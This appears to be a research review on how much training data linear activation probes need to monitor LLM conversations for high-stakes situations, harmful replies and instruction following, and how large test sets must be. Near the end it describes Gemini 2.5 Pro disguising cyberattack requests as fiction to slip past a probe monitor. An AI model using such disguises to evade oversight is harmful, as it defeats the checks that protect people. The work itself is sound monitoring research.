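A learning curve shows how a concept model's score changes as the number of training examples grows. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, a preprint by an independent researcher, compares such curves for three concepts:

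- The situation is high-stakes, as in McKenzie and colleagues.
- The assistant's reply could harm a person.
- The assistant's reply follows the user's instruction.

The first two concepts had four test sets each and instruction following had six, with 6,462 conversations in all. The main network was Gemma-3-27B-IT, and Checkervarty repeated the main experiments on three smaller language models. The concept models computed a linear score for each token and combined the scores with softmax pooling.

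Four other language models wrote the training conversations. The general prompt included a definition of the concept and an example, and the detailed prompt also included a description of the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty trained concept models on 10 to 590 of these conversations, half with the concept and half without, usually using eight random selections at each size.

The table gives the results for Gemma and the detailed prompts. The AUROC values are averages of the published scores over the test sets and the four language models that wrote the examples.

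| Concept | AUROC, 10 examples | AUROC, 80 examples | AUROC, 590 examples | Scores levelled off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 110–170 |
| Harmful reply | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 110–350 |
| Instruction followed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 350 or more |

A curve counts as level once no further doubling of the training set raises AUROC by more than 0.01. Random variation can move this point by about one step on the list of tested sizes, so the difference between 110 and 170 examples may be due to chance. The gap between instruction following and the other two concepts is more reliable, because two of the four instruction-following curves were still rising at 590 examples.

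A concept model's score can level off at a poor value as training examples are added. When Checkervarty trained the same type of concept model on conversations from the test collections themselves, all three concepts reached an AUROC of about 0.98. The models for harmful replies stopped improving well below that. With the general prompt, instruction following reached an average of only 0.71 at 590 examples. In one case, more data lowered the AUROC, from 0.78 with 80 examples by Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 with 590.

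The order of the concepts was similar for the smaller main networks, but the number of examples needed was different. Ten of the 18 curves for these networks were still rising at 590 examples. On the smallest network, Llama-3.2-1B, the concept models barely learned to detect instruction following. A concept model needs few examples only if the main network has already made the concept easy to read, as with the toy trains.

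### The half-gain size

The point where a curve levels off depends on an arbitrary cutoff and on which sizes the researcher tested. Checkervarty therefore also fitted each curve with

A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC after training on n examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it rises. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples needed for half of the possible improvement. When n equals m, the fraction is (U − L)/2 for any k.

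For example, two concepts could both have L = 0.60, U = 0.95 and k = 1 but different half-gain sizes. The first has a half-gain size of 22, the median that Checkervarty found for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies. The second has a half-gain size of 164, the median for instruction following. After 80 examples, the first concept model has an AUROC of 0.87 and the second has 0.71. After 590, they have 0.94 and 0.87. The second may eventually become as good as the first, but it needs more than seven times as many examples to reach the same AUROC.

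The concept and the test set together accounted for 42% to 45% of the variation in half-gain sizes, measured on a logarithmic scale. The main network, the language model that wrote the examples, and the level of detail in the prompt together accounted for less than 10%. However, for instruction following alone, the language model that wrote the examples mattered about as much as the test set.

A half-gain size estimated from a single curve is imprecise. For a third of the curves that rose at all, the 95% interval spanned more than a factor of ten. When a curve is still rising at 590 examples, the fit does not always show whether it is approaching a high level slowly or a lower level faster. The medians over many curves are therefore better evidence than any single value.

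### How far one kind of conversation stands in for another

Instruction following may need more examples because each case is harder to learn. Checkervarty tested this by training separate concept models on each kind of conversation, with one kind for each test set. For high-stakes situations, the kinds were chatbot conversations, medical documents, doctor-patient dialogues, and requests to a system that can operate other software.

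The second column of the next table gives the half-gain size when all the training examples were of the same kind as the test set, and the third gives it for a mixture of all kinds. The last column gives the share of the mixture's improvement that remained when Checkervarty removed the test set's kind from the mixture. All values are medians for synthetic examples.

| Concept | Own kind only | All kinds mixed | Improvement kept without own kind |
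|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Instruction followed | 11 | 117 | 67% |

Each kind of conversation needed only about 7 to 11 examples of its own, whatever the concept. The concepts differed in how well examples from one kind of conversation could substitute for examples from another. A model that had learned to recognize high stakes in medical documents could also recognize them elsewhere, but failures in handling instructions can be unrelated to one another. These failures included refusing a harmless request and contradicting a document the user had supplied, and learning to recognize a refusal does not help much in recognizing a contradiction.

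Suppose a concept covers six kinds of conversation, each with a half-gain size of 10, and training examples of one kind don't help with the others. A training set split equally among the six needs 60 examples to include 10 of each, so its half-gain size is 60. If examples of any kind worked equally well for all six, the half-gain size would be 10. With k = 1, reaching 90% of the possible improvement takes nine times the half-gain size, which is 540 examples in the first case and 90 in the second.

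If the developer leaves out one of the six kinds of example, no number of the other five will make up for it. Unequal shares also mean the training set must be larger. If one kind makes up only 5% of the set, the set needs 200 examples to include 10 of that kind. Neither problem matters much if the kinds can substitute for one another.

Checkervarty suggests estimating this in advance by training a concept model on one kind and testing it on the others. If T is the resulting AUROC and K is the number of kinds, the half-gain size of the mixture is roughly that of a single kind multiplied by

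R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If T is 1, the kinds are interchangeable and R is 1. If T is 0.5, the concept model does no better than chance on the other kinds and R equals K. For six kinds and a T of 0.8, R is 3. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 8 of 13 test sets with synthetic examples and 12 of 14 with examples from the test collections, so it is useful for planning but not for predicting an exact number.

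For instruction following with synthetic sets, part of the difference in half-gain size may have nothing to do with coverage. Mixed sets led to a higher final level than sets of a single kind (0.97 compared with 0.84), and half of a larger improvement naturally takes more examples. Conversations from the test collections provide stronger evidence for Checkervarty's explanation, because both kinds of training set led to nearly perfect scores and the mixture still needed 4.7 times as many examples.

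For one of the six test sets, the ratio with synthetic examples was about 32, but a lack of substitution alone would give at most 6. The imprecise fits may explain the difference. The kinds may also interfere with each other if a single set of weights must fit several different directions in the activations.

### A hundred labels for company reports

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) studied how to detect whether a sentence from a company report or news article concerned environmental, social or governance topics. For each topic, it used 2,000 sentences labelled by human experts. It tested four language models, which gives twelve combinations of model and topic.

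Hazenoot and colleagues trained a linear model on nearly every layer and combined the models' scores with logistic regression. They compared the result with the Recursive Feature Machine, which trains a non-linear predictor on the activations and extracts concept vectors from it. In seven of the twelve combinations, the linear models with 100 labels matched the accuracy of the Recursive Feature Machine's best concept vector with 1,000 labels. The margin was within one standard deviation in three of the seven. With 250 labels, the linear models matched that 1,000-label accuracy in nine combinations.

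They also compared the linear models with the language models' own answers when asked whether a sentence was about the topic. The linear models were at least as accurate in eight of the twelve combinations with 100 labels, and in eleven with 250.

Hazenoot and colleagues trained only the linear models on smaller sets for this comparison. The Recursive Feature Machine might also have done well with fewer than 1,000 labels, so these results do not show that the linear models are ten times as efficient.

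The figure of 100 also leaves out other labels that the method used. Each sentence appeared inside a prompt, usually one that defined the topic, and the researchers compared prompts for the linear models by their accuracy on all 2,000 labelled sentences. Checkervarty's counts similarly leave out the separate labelled conversations that the study used to decide when to stop training. These came from the same sources as the test sets and numbered 1,908 for high-stakes situations, 290 for harmful replies and 404 for instruction following. Choosing a stopping point takes far less information than fitting thousands of weights, but a developer with only 80 synthetic examples could not choose one this way.

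A large training set also doesn't show that a concept needs that many examples. Abdelwahab and colleagues created between 8,296 and 15,350 synthetic examples for each of four concepts and trained on 70% of them. Their linear models were still accurate when shrunk to fewer than 80 weights, which suggests that far fewer examples might have been enough.

### Sparse autoencoder features with few labels

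In principle, sparse autoencoders could reduce the number of labelled examples a monitor needs. If one of an autoencoder's features already responds to high-stakes situations, a few examples could be enough to find that feature and set a threshold. A linear model trained on the original activations, by contrast, has to learn thousands of weights.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders with concept models trained directly on activations, including cases with few labels. McKenzie and colleagues cite it among studies suggesting that sparse autoencoders are unreliable for monitoring, and say this is why they use concept models trained directly on activations.

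The saving also leaves out the examples needed to train the autoencoder. Abdelwahab and colleagues put the number at more than a billion, and every language model needs a new autoencoder. These examples need no labels, but the resulting features may not match the concept. A labelled collection can be reused for any number of language models.

### How many examples a reliable test needs

Showing that a concept model is good can take many more examples than training it. If a concept model is 90% accurate, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points on a 100-example test and about 1 point on a 1,000-example test. If two models' accuracies differed by 2 points, the 100-example test could easily rank them in the wrong order.

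Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, studied how much data such comparisons need. They measured statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a difference that exists, and aimed for at least 0.8. In one experiment, linear models predicted a sentence's tense from either BERT's activations or GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. The difference in accuracy was mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small to detect it reliably, but 4,096 were enough.

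Larger differences take fewer examples to detect. When Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with a copy they had damaged by training it on scrambled text, accuracy differed by about 13 points, and 256 test sentences were enough to detect the difference. On a task about word order, 16,384 sentences were not enough to reliably distinguish a linear model from one with a hidden layer, and the researchers concluded that there was probably no real difference.

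The experiments always used four training sentences for every test sentence, so they do not fully separate the effects of the two sets. The study also derives a formula for the number of training examples from learning theory, but its estimates are very conservative. For the comparison of BERT and GloVe, the formula gave about 300,000 training sentences after a pilot study with 1,024 test sentences, although 16,384 turned out to be enough.

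Monitors need especially large test sets because even a low rate of false alarms matters. One of the test sets for high-stakes situations has only 86 conversations, 43 of them low-stakes. A single false alarm among those 43 is a rate of 2.3%, so the set is too small to show whether a monitor meets a limit of 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 harmless conversations without a single false alarm, even if training the concept model took only 80 examples.

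### From synthetic examples to real traffic

Checkervarty also trained concept models on conversations from the collections that supplied the test sets. The table compares their AUROC with the averages for synthetic examples. The largest available sets had 590 conversations for high-stakes situations, 170 for harmful replies and 300 for instruction following.

| Concept | 80 synthetic | 590 synthetic | 80 from the test collections | Largest set from the test collections |
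|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Instruction followed | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

For high-stakes situations, synthetic examples did slightly better than the same number from the test collections. For harmful replies, 80 conversations from the test collections beat 590 synthetic ones, and for instruction following, 300 from the test collections beat 590 synthetic ones by a wide margin. Adding more synthetic examples of the same kind did not close the gap for instruction following, so example quality partly explains it. The scores also depended strongly on the prompt. When a language model wrote prompts after reading conversations from a test set, scores on that test set differed by up to 0.23 between prompts.

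Checkervarty wrote the detailed prompts for the synthetic examples knowing how the test sets were made. A developer may not have this advantage and can only describe the kinds of conversation they expect. If users bring a new kind, the result depends on whether examples of the expected kinds can substitute for examples of the new one. They can't for instruction following, where the detailed prompt mattered most.

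Even the test sets are only a substitute for real traffic. One of the four sets for high-stakes situations is synthetic, and many of the bad replies in the instruction-following sets are templated refusals or paraphrases of an earlier answer. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label both the training and the test conversations, and found that people mostly agreed with its labels. But they discarded conversations with ambiguous stakes, which a monitor in use must also classify.

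The test sets were also half positive, but the concept may be rare in practice, which would lower precision. At a false alarm rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best concept model detected 43% of high-stakes conversations. If only one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, about 4% of the model's alarms would be correct, compared with 98% in a balanced test set. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend passing uncertain cases to a larger language model.

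Some users will also try to avoid detection. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise requests for cyberattacks as part of a story. The monitor they selected for further experiments, which had not been trained on such disguises, missed 42% of these requests, compared with 9% of ordinary short requests.

Labelling some real traffic would address several of these gaps, but finding enough high-stakes examples could take a lot of reading. Half of the 32 examples in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment were high-stakes. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, someone would have to read about 16,000 to find 16. A developer could label only the conversations that the monitor scores highly, but these would not include the high-stakes ones it misses.
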